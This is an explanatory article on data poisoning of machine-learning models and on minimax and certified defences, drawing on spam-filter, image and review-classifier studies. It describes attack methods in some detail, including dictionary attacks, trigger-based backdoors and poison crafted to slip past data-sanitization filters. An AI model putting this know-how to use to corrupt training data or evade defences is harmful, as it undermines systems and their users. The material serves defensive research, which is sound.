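# Minimax defence against data poisoning: what a worst-case guarantee costs in ordinary performance

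## What is data poisoning, and what does a minimax defence promise?

Data poisoning is the adding, deleting or altering of training data to damage or steer the model trained on it. The US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first known attack to 2006, against software that learned to recognise computer worms. Attacks on spam filters followed in 2008, and researchers have since poisoned image classifiers, malware detectors and language systems. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) traces the problem to an assumption in nearly all machine learning that the training data resemble what the model will meet in use. One response is a minimax defence, in which the designer chooses the available learning method that does least badly under the most damaging attack within a stated limit. The designer usually accepts somewhat worse results when nobody attacks.

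In a spam filter, for example, the training data are messages that users have marked as spam or legitimate. A program uses them to compute a model, here a table of word scores, which then sorts new mail. A loss measures how wrong the model is on one message. In the simplest version, it is 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise. The test error is the average of this 0-or-1 loss over messages that were not used in training.

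Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, attacked SpamBayes, a popular filter of this kind. Before smoothing, SpamBayes gives each word the score s / (s + h), where s is the share of spam messages containing the word and h is the share of legitimate messages containing it. Suppose an inbox holds 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and "invoice" appears in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones (the counts are invented). Its score is about 0.09, so the filter treats the word as a sign of legitimate mail. An attacker then sends 101 messages that each contain an entire English dictionary. Users correctly report them as spam, so "invoice" now appears in 106 of 5,101 spam messages, and its score rises to about 0.68. The same thing happens to most other ordinary words. In the experiment, on 10,000 messages, 101 attack emails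 made SpamBayes misfile so much legitimate mail that most users would have had no reason to keep it on.

Attackers also try data poisoning outside the laboratory. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes spammers reporting masses of spam to Gmail as "not spam", with at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

### The game

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, write the contest down as a game with a fixed order of play:

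1. A clean training set of n examples comes from the true distribution of the data.
2. The attacker looks at the clean set and adds εn poisoned examples, where ε is the attack budget.
3. The defender trains on the mixture and obtains a model.
4. The defender pays the test loss, which is the model's average loss on fresh, unpoisoned examples from the true distribution.

Here the attacker adds poison to the clean data, and ε is the amount added as a fraction of the clean data. With 10,000 clean messages and ε = 0.03, the attacker adds 300 messages, which make up 2.9% of the final training set. Other authors define ε as a fraction of the final training set. The difference is negligible for small budgets, but poison equal to 30% of the clean data is only 23% of the final training set, so figures from different papers are not always directly comparable.

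The defender trains last but decides first. In the version that Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, give, the opening move is the defender's choice of a learning procedure, and the attacker then responds to it. This makes the attacker adaptive: someone who knows the defence and designs the attack against it. Write A for a defence, meaning the whole procedure from throwing out suspicious examples to fitting the model, D_c for the clean data, D_p for the poison and L for the test loss. The minimax choice is then the defence that achieves

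$$\min_{A}\ \max_{|D_p|\,\le\,\varepsilon n}\ L\big(A(D_c \cup D_p)\big)$$

For each defence, some attack within the budget causes the highest test loss. The minimax defence is the one for which this loss is lowest.

The minimax defence guarantees that the test loss will not exceed that number, whatever the attacker does within the budget. This guarantee can still be weak, because the minimax defence is only the best of those available. On a collection of film reviews, Steinhardt and colleagues tested filters that discard reviews too far from the centre of their class (positive or negative), and they gave the filters the true centres, which no real defender knows. Adding 3% poisoned reviews still raised the test error from 12% to 23%.

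A minimax defence is different from a certificate, which is a proved upper bound on the harm that any attack within the budget can do to one particular defence. A defence can have a certificate without being the minimax choice, since another defence may have a lower worst-case loss. In practice, researchers mostly prove these bounds for one defence at a time and then compare the results.

### Why there has to be a budget

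Barreno and colleagues remark that if the attacker writes all of the training data, it is hard to see how anyone could learn anything useful from it. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant, 2016) shows that the problem can arise even when exactly half the points are real. The attacker can make the fake half an exact copy of the real distribution, shifted far to one side. A defender trying to estimate the average then sees two equally convincing clusters and cannot tell which is real, even with unlimited computing power. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (2025) states more generally that almost every statistical task becomes impossible once an adversary corrupts a large fraction of the samples.

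Two methods get around this by changing the task, and neither gives a single trustworthy answer from untrusted data alone. Charikar and colleagues let the algorithm return a short list of answers, at least one of which is accurate. Alternatively, the defender can check a few examples by hand and use them to pick from the list. The number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the list's length.

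Smaller poisoning budgets also limit what a learner can achieve. Kearns and Li proved in 1993, as Barreno and colleagues recount, that an attacker with arbitrary control over a fraction β of the training examples can in general stop a learner from reaching an error rate e whenever β ≥ e/(1 + e). For a target error of 5%, controlling about 4.8% of the data is enough. So, as a rough rule, a learner that must cope with any data distribution cannot guarantee an error rate much below the poisoned share. Error can be far lower on easy datasets. For telling handwritten 1s from 7s, Steinhardt and colleagues computed an approximate upper bound of 7% error with 30% poison added, again with a filter that knew the true class centres.

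Stating a budget does not by itself protect a model. Steinhardt and colleagues point out that when a defender trains naively on all the data, even one poisoned point can in some cases change the model arbitrarily. An ordinary average has the same weakness, because a single extreme enough value can move it by any amount.

The budget must also specify which kinds of change the attacker can make. Steinhardt and colleagues let the attacker only add data, because systems constantly take in new reviews and feedback, whereas altering stored data would require a break-in. Nelson and colleagues let the attacker write any message body but no headers, and assume that every attack email is labelled "spam". Other work lets the attacker change only labels.

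The unit used to count poisoned data also matters. In one version of the dictionary attack, the attack emails made up 2% of the messages but contained about 6.4 times as many words as the whole original dataset. A defender who had also capped message length would have faced a much weaker attacker at the same nominal ε.

### Overall damage, chosen victims and hidden triggers

The dictionary attack targets overall accuracy. NIST calls this kind of attack an availability attack, because it makes the system useless, and other authors call it indiscriminate. Such an attack has to change the model substantially. According to NIST, anyone monitoring the usual performance figures can generally detect it, although the model may already be in use by then.

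A targeted attack is meant to change the prediction on particular inputs while leaving overall accuracy largely intact. Nelson and colleagues imagine a contractor who wants a rival's bid to be filtered as spam. The contractor sends the victim spam containing the names of the rival's company, products and staff, and the filter learns to associate those words with spam. In tests on an inbox of 5,000 messages, with 300 attack emails, an attacker who guessed only 30% of the words in the target email changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets, though this figure is rough because there were only 20 targets. Targeting can also let spam through, as in Barreno and colleagues' example of a filter that looks only at single words. The attacker first sends a harmless message, "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", so that the filter will later accept a sales pitch made of the same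 words, "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!"

Targeted attacks require less control over the training set than attacks on overall accuracy do, according to *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018). How much control they require depends on the target. In *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) took a set of several thousand handwritten digits and found a "0" that a classifier could classify as a "4" after a change to just two training labels. Their measure is pessimistic because it counts the label changes needed for some linear classifier to fit the altered data and misclassify the digit, and a given training program might well produce a different classifier.

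A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. In BadNets, the 2017 attack that NIST lists as the first of this type, the attacker adds a small patch to some training images and changes their labels to a class the attacker chooses. The model learns to associate the patch with that class, and then assigns any image with the patch to it. The model can still appear to work normally on images without the patch.

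Backdoor attacks overlap with evasion, which means manipulating a model's inputs after training. Bursztein describes a spammer who noticed that when the same multipart attachment appeared several times in an email, Gmail displayed only the last one. The spammer put the names of reputable websites in an earlier, invisible part. This trick may get the spammer's own message through, but it doesn't change the filter. Poisoning changes the filter itself, so it can cause mistakes on the mail of people who have no dealings with the attacker. A backdoor requires both poisoned examples during training and a trigger in the input later. NIST describes it as the only attack in the literature that needs control of both training and test data.

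### Worst case over attacks, average over inputs

The minimax formula takes the worst case over attacks, but the test loss inside it is an average over inputs. Suppose a filter is proved to have at most 5% error under any attack within the budget, and 10,000 messages arrive in a month. The filter can still make about 500 mistakes, on any of the messages, so it could misclassify the rival's bid every time without violating the guarantee.

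The gap is wider for backdoors, because test loss measures performance on ordinary inputs, which do not contain the trigger. A model could therefore produce the attacker's chosen output every time the trigger appears and still meet a tight bound on average test loss.

The defender can fix this by replacing L in the formula with the loss on one chosen input. The minimum and maximum work as before, and the resulting guarantee covers that input. Each input needs its own proof. Certified accuracy is the share of test examples for which a proof of correct classification succeeds, which is different from an upper bound on average loss.

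### What "average case" means

Barreno and colleagues warn that making algorithms more robust against worst-case attacks "will generally make them less effective on average". For defences that remove outliers, one reason is that honest data also contain unusual examples, and a strict filter removes them along with the poison. But "on average" can mean several things, and the best defence may depend on which is meant.

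Two imaginary spam filters show how the minimax rule chooses. Filter A misfiles 3% of mail when nobody attacks and 30% under the worst attack. Filter B misfiles 5% with no attack and 8% under the worst one. If "average" performance means performance in an ordinary month with no attack, also called clean performance, A is better. The minimax rule picks B because its worst-case error is lower, however rare attacks are.

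A defender who is willing to assign a probability to being attacked can instead average the error rates with and without an attack, weighted by that probability. Suppose that every attack is the worst possible one. If an attack comes in one month out of a hundred, A averages 3.27% errors and B 5.03%. If it comes in one month out of five, A averages 8.4% and B 5.6%, so B becomes the better choice. This weighted figure is average-case performance, and it equals clean performance when the probability of attack is zero.

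The probability of an attack can be derived from a game between attacker and defender instead of being assumed. *Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* (2026) models vehicles that train a shared model together, and assigns a cost to both attacking and defending. Defending is worthwhile during an attack if it costs no more than the damage it prevents, but any defence that has a cost is wasted if there is no attack. For some combinations of costs, the equilibrium is a probability of attacking and a probability of defending, rather than a fixed choice for either side.

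"Average" can also mean an average over data distributions, that is, over the different problems on which someone might use the defence. Such an average need not involve attacks at all. It can mislead when results vary widely between datasets, as they did for Steinhardt and colleagues. When their filter used the true class centres, none of the attacks they tried pushed the error above 4% on two image datasets, even with 30% poison, but 3% poison nearly doubled the error on the film reviews. A mean over the three datasets would not describe the result on any of them. Statisticians often take the maximum over data distributions as well as over attacks, so that the guarantee covers the worst case of both.

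From here on, the cost of a defence means the clean performance lost by using it on a given task, and "average-case performance" means performance weighted by the probability of attack. Clean performance is easier to measure because it requires only an unpoisoned training set and a test set. Average-case performance also requires the probability of attack, which few defenders can estimate with any confidence.

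## Why plan for the worst attack instead of the likely one?

One reason to use a minimax defence is that it is hard to estimate how often attacks will come. Defenders also cannot list every attack in advance or count on keeping the defence secret, and attackers can change tactics once they see it.

### Unlisted attacks and leaked defences

A defence built from past attacks works best when future attacks look similar. An online shop, for example, could train a detector on known fraudulent transactions and use it to clean new training data. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang argue in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* that future poison need not look like past poison, and they think such detectors are better suited to natural errors than to adversaries. *Weaponizing Ground Truth* (2026) describes an attack on malware detectors in which the poisoned files are valid Windows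 programs that closely resemble normal ones. Existing defences reduced the attack's success for only a few detectors.

The argument about secrecy comes from cryptography. In 1883, Auguste Kerckhoffs published six principles for military ciphers, one of which was that a system should cause no trouble if the enemy stole it. In the modern version, only the key has to stay secret, and the designer treats everything else as public (Petitcolas, 2023, *Kerckhoffs' Principle*). Claude Shannon's version was "the enemy knows the system". Petitcolas argues more broadly that any secret can leak, so a system should have few secrets and they should be easy to replace.

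A filter's design is a poor secret to rely on because it is hard to replace if it leaks. The owner of a leaked password can change it in a minute, but a defender whose rule for discarding training examples leaks has to find another rule and retrain the model.

Kerckhoffs's principle is advice to designers, though, and doesn't establish how much real attackers know. Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer (2012), in *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems*, say it is usually pessimistic to assume that attackers have full knowledge, because email providers and credit card companies don't fully disclose their security measures.

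### Poison that passes the filters

Koh and colleagues tested what happens when the attacker does know the defence. They gave the attacker the clean training data, the test data, the defender's training procedure and a budget of 3%. The defender discarded the most suspicious 5% of each class and trained a linear classifier on the rest. Test error rose from 3% to 24% on the Enron emails and from 12% to 29% on the IMDB film reviews. They ran each attack against five filters separately and judged it by its result against the most effective one. None of the older attacks they tried got past the filters.

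| What the filter discards | How the poison gets through |
|---|---|
| Points far from the centre of their class | The attacker searches only among points within the allowed distance |
| Points far from their class centre, measured along the line joining the two centres | The attacker searches only within the allowed band |
| Points far from their fifth-nearest neighbour | Poisoned points sit close together, so they are one another's neighbours |
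| Points outside the few directions that account for most of the variation in the data | A tight cluster of poison can become part of that main variation |
| Points that a model trained on all the data fits badly | The attacker uses poison that the corrupted model will fit well |

A filter's feasible set is the set of examples it lets through. For the two filters based on class centres, 3% poison barely moves the centres, so the attacker can work out the feasible set from the clean data and look for the most harmful points inside it.

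An attacker loses little by clustering the poison. Koh and colleagues proved this for two common linear classifiers, support vector machines and logistic regression, with two classes. If an attacker can produce a model with many different poisoned points, the attacker can also produce it with copies of just two, one in each class. The proof requires each class's feasible set to be fixed and convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points. Adding a little random noise to the copies keeps a defender from deleting them as duplicates.

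The filter that discards badly fitted points is harder to get past, because what it discards depends on the model the defender ends up with. The attacker chooses that model first, training a "decoy" on the clean data plus some test examples with reversed labels. The decoy makes many mistakes on the test data but still fits the clean training data fairly well. The attacker then looks for poison that would make the decoy the best fit to the combined data, and keeps only points that the decoy fits well. One version of this attack raised the error on the Enron emails to 17% in 27 seconds.

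Each poisoned point can therefore look ordinary by itself. Together they do damage because they all pull the model the same way, whereas unusual genuine examples tend to pull it in different directions.

Secrecy helped the defender somewhat. When the attacker did not know the test data, the three attacks designed by Koh and colleagues reached 10.9%, 16.5% and 19.0% error on the Enron emails, down from 18.3%, 22.6% and 23.7%. Even without the test data, the weakest attack more than tripled the original 3% error. Hiding the training algorithm or the loss function made little difference under most filters, but it greatly reduced the damage under the one that discards badly fitted points. These experiments covered only linear classifiers, and the attacks were less effective on two image datasets.

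Adapting to a defence can also weaken an attack. *TraceGuard* (2026) tests a filter for images paired with text. After one attacker varied the wording of the poison, the filter caught only 12.67% of it, and the attack's success rate after filtering rose from 1.55% to 16.49%. Another attacker got 99% of the poison through by changing both images and text, but even without a filter, those changes cut the attack's success rate from 87% to 8%.

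A second line of defence can also help. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (2026) tests this on models that summarise text. Adapting the poison reduced the share that a data filter caught from 90.4% to 73.8%, but a separate check on the finished models still flagged every poisoned one. In both studies, the researchers designed the attacks on their own defence, so a determined outsider might do better.

### What the minimax choice costs when attacks are rare

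Suppose a company can choose among three defences, whose error rates are invented for this example. Let p be the probability that the worst attack happens in a given month.

| Defence | Error with no attack | Error under the worst attack | Expected error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5% | 40% | 5 + 35p |
| B | 7% | 20% | 7 + 13p |
| C | 12% | 15% | 12 + 3p |

A company that follows the minimax rule picks C, because C has the lowest worst-case error, 15%. In every month without an attack, its error is 7 percentage points higher than it would have been with A.

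A and B have the same expected error when 5 + 35p = 7 + 13p, so p is about 9%. B and C have the same expected error when p is 50%. A therefore has the lowest expected error if attacks come in fewer than about one month in eleven, B if they come more often than that but in less than half of months, and C if they come in more than half. If p is 1%, the expected error is 12.03% for C and 5.35% for A.

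Even this calculation overstates the case for C, because it assumes that every attack is the worst one possible. If a typical attack adds only half as much error, both break-even points double, to about 18% and 100%, and C never has a lower expected error than B.

On these figures, minimax is hard to justify unless attacks are very common. But the calculation assumes that p is the same whichever defence the company picks. An attacker who can see the defence might attack A every month and never attack C.

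### When attack frequency depends on the defence

*Clean-label Poisoning Attack and Defense Game for Federated Learning in Vehicular Networks* models poisoning as a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker's reward is the probability that the attack succeeds, r_A without the defence and r_D with it. Attacking has a cost c_A and defending has a cost c_D, both in the same units as the reward. The defence prevents a loss of Δ = r_A − r_D, so it is worth using during an attack if c_D is at most Δ. The attacker's best response is to attack an undefended system if c_A is at most r_A, and a defended one only if c_A is at most r_D.

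If attacking costs less than r_D, the attacker gains from it even against the defence, so the attacker always attacks, and the defender always defends as long as c_D is below Δ. If attacking costs more than r_A, the attacker never attacks, so the defender doesn't need to defend.

Between those two costs, and with a defence that costs less than Δ, no fixed pair of choices is stable. A defended system isn't worth attacking, but a system that nobody attacks isn't worth defending, and an undefended system is worth attacking again. Both sides therefore randomise. The attacker attacks just often enough that defending costs the defender exactly as much as it saves, so c_D = pΔ and

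$$p = \frac{c_D}{\Delta}$$

Suppose an attack succeeds 80% of the time without the defence and 20% with it, defending costs 0.06, and attacking costs 0.5 (these numbers are again invented). The attacker then attacks with probability 0.06/0.6, or 10%, and the defender defends with probability (r_A − c_A)/Δ = (0.8 − 0.5)/0.6, or 50%.

The formula for p does not include the attacker's cost, so raising that cost from 0.5 to 0.7 leaves the attack probability at 10%. The defender, however, now needs to defend only 17% of the time. Halving the cost of defence halves the attack probability. *When Should You Defend Your Classifier* (2021) finds a similar randomised equilibrium for attacks on a model's inputs.

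The vehicular game assumes that both sides choose at the same time. If the defender in the example could publicly commit to defending every time, the attacker would stay away, because attacking subtracts 0.5 from its payoff and succeeds only 20% of the time. The defender would lose only the 0.06 subtracted for defending, compared with an average of 0.08 when both sides randomise. Having the defender commit first is closer to the order of play in the minimax game.

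The same reasoning can change which of A, B and C is best. Suppose the attacker sees the chosen defence and launches the worst attack only if the error it adds is worth more than the cost of attacking, with both measured in percentage points. The company's error is then:

| Cost of attacking | With A | With B | With C | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 40% | 20% | 15% | C |
| 10 points | 40% | 20% | 12% | C |
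| 20 points | 40% | 7% | 12% | B |
| 40 points | 5% | 7% | 12% | A |

When an attacker must give up 10 points to attack, C is the best choice even though nobody attacks a company that uses it. A manager who saw no attacks in years of records might decide that C was a waste, switch to A and end up with 40% error. When an attacker must give up 20 points, B is enough to deter the attack, and a company that follows the minimax rule accepts 5 points of extra error with no benefit.

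These are models of incentives, and nobody has measured such costs for real poisoners. The vehicular game also omits lost clean performance from the defender's cost because its defence barely changed clean accuracy, but for a defence like C that loss would be the main cost.

A better defence doesn't always help the defender. *Content Filtering with Inattentive Information Consumers* (2022) models an attacker who chooses how much malicious content to send through a filter to readers. The attacker keeps the amount low enough that readers don't find it worth checking what they read, and in some cases a better filter leaves both its operator and the readers worse off.

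### Opposed interests and other motives

*Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains worst-case play with a choice between two chess moves. One wins a pawn whatever the opponent does, while the other wins a rook against almost every reply but loses the queen against one. A player facing a strong opponent should take the pawn, because the opponent wants to find that reply.

In a two-player zero-sum game, one side's gain is the other's loss. Minimax strategies are also equilibrium strategies in such a game, so if both sides use them, neither can do better by changing strategy alone. Koh and colleagues model poisoning this way, with an attacker who wants to raise the same test error that the defender wants to lower. *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty* (2021) concludes that, in a game meant to represent spam, fraud and network intrusion, the defender's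 equilibrium strategy must also be minimax, even if the attacker sees it first.

The players may need to randomise for this to work. According to *Robust Probability Updating* (2015), a pair of fixed worst-case strategies is an equilibrium when the two sides' best guarantees are equal, so that neither gains from moving second. But *Mixed Strategy Game Model Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (Samavi, 2019) proves that in one game between a poisoner and a defender with a filter, no fixed attack and fixed defence are best responses to each other, so the defender randomises. The random draw works rather like a cryptographic key, since the attacker may know every possible filter and its probability but not which one the defender will use.

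Minimax is pessimistic when the attacker wants something other than the defender's maximum loss. Brückner and colleagues give the example of a fraudster who wants to make money from stolen account details. That goal conflicts with an email provider's goal of catching spam without blocking legitimate mail, but it is not the exact opposite, because the attack that hurts the provider most may earn the fraudster nothing.

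Brückner and colleagues instead compute the equilibrium from both sides' actual losses, in a game where the adversary changes the data the model receives in use. This requires much more information than minimax, for which the defender needs to know only their own losses and what the attacker can do. In their game, the two sides must act simultaneously, know each other's losses and options, and behave rationally, and there must be only one equilibrium. If there are several and the two sides aim for different ones, the result can be arbitrarily bad for both.

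Poisoners may also hold back to avoid detection. In *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2026) argue that a defender who notices the poison may discard the whole training set, so a sensible attacker accepts less damage per poisoned point to lower the risk of discovery. This restraint doesn't justify a weaker defence, because in their experiments on models that predict a number, these subtler attacks got past existing defences without being designed for any of them, and some defended models did worse than undefended ones.

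Carnerero-Cano and colleagues say that most earlier work assumed an attacker who wants only to maximise damage. A defence that looks for conspicuous poison can miss a more cautious attacker. A certificate that covers every attack within the budget includes the cautious ones if its assumptions hold. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues think the assumptions behind several existing methods usually don't hold.

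### The Bayesian objection

A Bayesian would object that minimax ignores information about how likely an attack is. The rule picks C whether the company expects an attack every week or once a decade. A company with good evidence that attacks are rare has no reason to choose as though one were certain.

In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues (2020) develop a version of this approach that allows for attackers who respond to the defence. They reject the usual game-theory assumption that each side knows the other's goals and beliefs, which they doubt holds in security because adversaries try to conceal information. Their defender instead puts a probability distribution over what the attacker might want and believe. For each possible defence, the defender draws many attackers from this distribution, works out what each would do, and uses the results to estimate the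 probability of each attack given that defence. The defender then chooses the defence with the highest expected utility.

In the invented example, suppose the company thinks there is a 20% chance that the attacker will attack only if it adds more than 10 points of error, a 50% chance that this threshold is 20 points and a 30% chance that it is 40. The probability of an attack is then 70% with A, 20% with B and zero with C. The expected errors are 29.5%, 9.6% and 12%, so B is best, and the calculation does not lead to the minimax choice even though it allows for deterrence. C is better than B only if the company puts the chance of the 10-point threshold above about 38%.

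Planning for the likely attack requires estimating how probable each attack is. Past attack rates are a weak guide because attackers were responding to the defences in place at the time. When the attacker cannot see the defence, the defender also has to guess what defence the attacker expects, which depends on what the attacker believes about the defender's guesses, and so on. Rios Insua and colleagues stop this regress at the point where the defender runs out of information, and suggest using a distribution there that expresses no particular knowledge. The final answer may then depend on a number that nobody had evidence for.

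Underestimating p can also add more error than overestimating it. Suppose the company estimates p at 5% and picks A, but the true figure is 50%. Its expected error is 22.5%, which is 9 percentage points above the 13.5% it would get with B or C. If it picks C and the true figure is 5%, its expected error is 12.15%, which is 5.4 points above the 6.75% it would get with A. With other error rates, overestimating p could be the worse mistake.

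The Bayesian approach seems stronger when a defender has long records of similar attacks and the attackers cannot easily study the defence. Minimax is easier to justify when one capable attacker can study the system first and a single success would do great harm. Defenders with partial knowledge can use rules that fall between the two. Minimax still requires some guesswork about attackers, because the defender has to decide how much poison the budget should allow.

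## How is the worst-case loss of a defence calculated?

To follow the minimax rule, a defender needs to know the worst-case loss of every available defence. Testing known attacks gives only a lower limit on that loss, and the defender can't try every possible attack. An attacker with a budget of 300 poisoned emails chooses the contents of all 300, and the defender would have to train a new model for each possible set to measure its effect.

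Steinhardt and colleagues avoid this problem for filters followed by simple classifiers. They calculate a number that is much easier to compute than the worst-case loss and, under two assumptions, is never lower than it. The calculation also produces an attack, so the defender can compare this upper bound with damage an attacker could actually cause.

### From the test loss to a simpler game

The defender first discards every example outside a feasible set, F, then chooses the model parameters, θ, that give the lowest total loss on the remaining examples. The loss has to be convex in θ, which means that training can't get stuck at a minimum that isn't the lowest one.

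In their experiments, Steinhardt and colleagues used the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), where m is the margin. The margin is positive if the model classifies an example correctly and negative if it doesn't. The loss is 0 at a margin of 1 or more, 1 at a margin of 0, and 3 at a margin of −2. Since every misclassified example has a loss of at least 1, the average hinge loss is never below the error rate, so a bound of 0.07 on the average loss also limits the error rate to 7%.

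The derivation changes the worst-case test loss in three steps:

1. Replace the test loss with the average loss on the clean training data. This is an approximation, and it works if there is enough data and the model does not overfit.
2. Add the loss on the poison that passed the filter. A loss is never negative, so the total can only go up.
3. Assume that the defender trains on all the clean data, including the clean examples that the filter would have discarded. This is also an approximation, and it works if the filter discards little that matters.

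The result is the quantity

$$M=\max_{D_p\subseteq F}\ \min_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{n}\Big[\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\sum_{(x,y)\in D_p}\ell(\theta;x,y)\Big]$$

where ℓ is the loss on one example. Before step 2, the attacker wanted to raise the loss on clean data, while the learner wanted to lower the loss on clean and poisoned data together. Now they are fighting over the same number, which makes the game much easier to solve.

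Because the third step includes all the clean data in M, M leaves out any accuracy lost when the filter discards clean examples. A filter strict enough to reject nearly everything would have an excellent M and might still produce a useless model. One example threshold from Steinhardt and colleagues removes 30% of the data, so a defender has to measure clean performance separately.

### Letting the attacker move last

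In M, the attacker still has to choose a whole set of poisoned points, and the learner responds. Steinhardt and colleagues swap the order, so that the learner commits to a model and the attacker responds to it. Moving last is an advantage, so the swap can only raise the value of the game. It also makes the attacker's problem simple, because the best attack on a fixed model is to find the one point in F with the highest loss and use it εn times. The value of the new game is the minimum over θ of

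$$U(\theta)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in D_c}\ell(\theta;x,y)+\varepsilon\max_{(x,y)\in F}\ell(\theta;x,y)$$

U(θ) is the average clean loss plus ε times the largest loss of any single point in the feasible set. Every θ gives an upper bound on M, and the θ with the lowest U gives the tightest one.

The algorithm starts with θ = 0 and repeats three operations εn times:

1. Find the point in F that the current model fits worst.
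2. Calculate U(θ) and keep the lowest value so far.
3. Move θ a small step in the direction that lowers U.

At the end, the lowest value of U is the upper bound on M, and the εn worst points together form an attack. Training a model on the clean data plus these points gives a total loss that can't exceed M, because M is the maximum over all attacks. M therefore lies between this loss and the upper bound.

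They end up close together because the learner has been improving its model against the points that make up the attack. If some model could fit the clean data and all those points with a loss far below U, the learner would have moved towards it. Steinhardt and colleagues prove that the gap is at most the learner's average regret. Regret is the total loss over all the steps minus the total for the best single model in hindsight. For many standard learning methods, regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, so the average shrinks. If regret grows with the square root of the number of steps, using four times as many poisoned points halves the bound on the gap.

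A small gap confirms only that the value of M is accurate. M could still be far from the real worst-case test loss if one of the two approximations fails, or if the loss on the poison makes up most of the total.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose that each example is a single number, z, and that the model multiplies it by θ to get the margin. All the clean examples are at z = 1. The filter lets through anything from −r to 1, so a larger r means a looser filter. For θ between 0 and 1, the clean loss is 1 − θ and the worst poison sits at −r, with a loss of 1 + rθ. This gives

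$$U(\theta)=(1-\theta)+\varepsilon(1+r\theta)=1+\varepsilon-\theta(1-\varepsilon r)$$

Raising θ from 0 to 1 lowers the clean-data part of U by 1 and raises the poison part by εr. If εr is below 1, the learner does best at θ = 1, where U is ε(1 + r). If εr is above 1, the learner does best at θ = 0, where U is 1 + ε. Values of θ below 0 or above 1 make U larger.

With ε = 0.1, two filters give very different results:

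| θ | Clean loss | U when r = 2 | U when r = 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.3 |

The minimum is 0.3 with the tighter filter and 1.1 with the looser one. At the second minimum, the model no longer fits the clean data and assigns every example a margin of zero.

The bound of 0.3 is much too high. Poison at −2 is too weak to outweigh the clean data, so the learner still picks θ = 1 and its clean loss is zero. The entire 0.3 is loss on the poison, which step 2 added to the total.

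The bound of 1.1 is nearly exact. If the attacker puts all the poison at −12, the model with the lowest total loss has θ = −1/12. It fits the poison perfectly and gets every clean example wrong, with a clean loss of about 1.08. The bound is therefore tightest when the model fits the poison, as Steinhardt and colleagues point out.

### What the calculation showed in 2017

Steinhardt and colleagues tested support vector machines, which are linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss. Two of their datasets were images: 13,007 handwritten 1s and 7s from the MNIST collection, and 1,800 pictures in a set called Dogfish. The filter combined the two tests based on class centres: overall distance, and distance along the line joining them. In one set of experiments it knew the true centres. In the other it estimated them from the poisoned data, as a real defender would have to. With 30% poison,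 the results were:

| Dataset | Certified bound on error, true centres | Highest error in any attack tried, true centres | Error under attack, estimated centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 1 versus 7 | 7% | 4% or less | 40% |
| Dogfish | 10% | 4% or less | 22% |

When the filter knew the true centres, the model fitted the poison almost perfectly except at small budgets, so the bound was close to the real damage. Most attack points were near a single location at the edge of the feasible set. Two simpler attacks did less damage. One copied clean points with the opposite label, and the other gradually moved poison points to raise the test loss.

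The bounds were looser for text. A poisoned email or film review has to contain whole words, but the calculation tends to produce fractions of words. Steinhardt and colleagues ignored this restriction when computing the upper bound, which kept it valid but made it higher. Building an attack from whole words required a harder optimisation, and the IMDB film reviews, with 89,527 distinct words, were too large for their solver, so they rounded the fractional solution instead. The resulting attack raised the error from 12% to 23%, and a better search might have found a more damaging attack.

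They attribute the difference between images and reviews to the number of irrelevant features. Thousands of words have little to do with whether a review is positive, and each one gives the attacker more room inside the feasible set without moving the two classes further apart.

### Filters that the attacker can move

U(θ) assumes that the feasible set is fixed. Some real filters meet this condition, such as one that accepts only documents whose words are all on an approved list. A filter that estimates class centres from the training data does not, because poisoned points in that data can shift the centres and so change which points the filter accepts.

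In the attack on MNIST with 30% poison, almost all the poison sat at one location. It pulled the estimated centre of its class towards that location, which rotated the band of points that the filter accepted. The filter then accepted poison far outside the original feasible set.

The worst-case loss is harder to calculate when the filter depends on the poisoned data. The attacker can no longer simply copy the single worst point, because all the poison has to fit inside the region that it creates. Two attacks that each pass the filter may fail it when mixed, so the proof that the attack comes close to the bound no longer works. For two-class support vector machines, Steinhardt and colleagues showed that the worst attack needs at most four distinct points. They found the best locations with a standard solver, but used a random search to decide how much poison to put at each. That search can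 miss the worst split, so these bounds are less reliable than the ones for fixed filters.

The handwritten digits were still safe at budgets of up to 5%, with a training loss of at most 0.12. The 40% error at the larger budget shows that evaluating a filter with information no defender has can be misleading.

Steinhardt and colleagues intended the method for comparing designs. It requires the clean training data, which a defender whose data may already contain poison doesn't have. A designer can run it on a known clean dataset and choose the filter with the smaller bound, but that bound is not a certificate for a model trained later on other data. How informative it is about that model depends on how similar the two datasets are, and the results for digits and film reviews were very different.

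The method also requires a convex loss. A neural network's loss is not convex, so training can end in any of many local minima, and an attacker may be able to cause it to end in a bad one. U(θ) is then no longer an upper bound on the worst-case loss.

### Following the parameters through training

*Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) avoids the need for convexity by bounding the training process itself. At each step of training a neural network, the program takes a batch of examples, calculates how a small change in each parameter would affect the loss on each example (the gradient), averages the gradients and adjusts the parameters. Abstract Gradient Training keeps a lower and an upper limit for each parameter, wide enough to include every value that an attack within the budget could produce.

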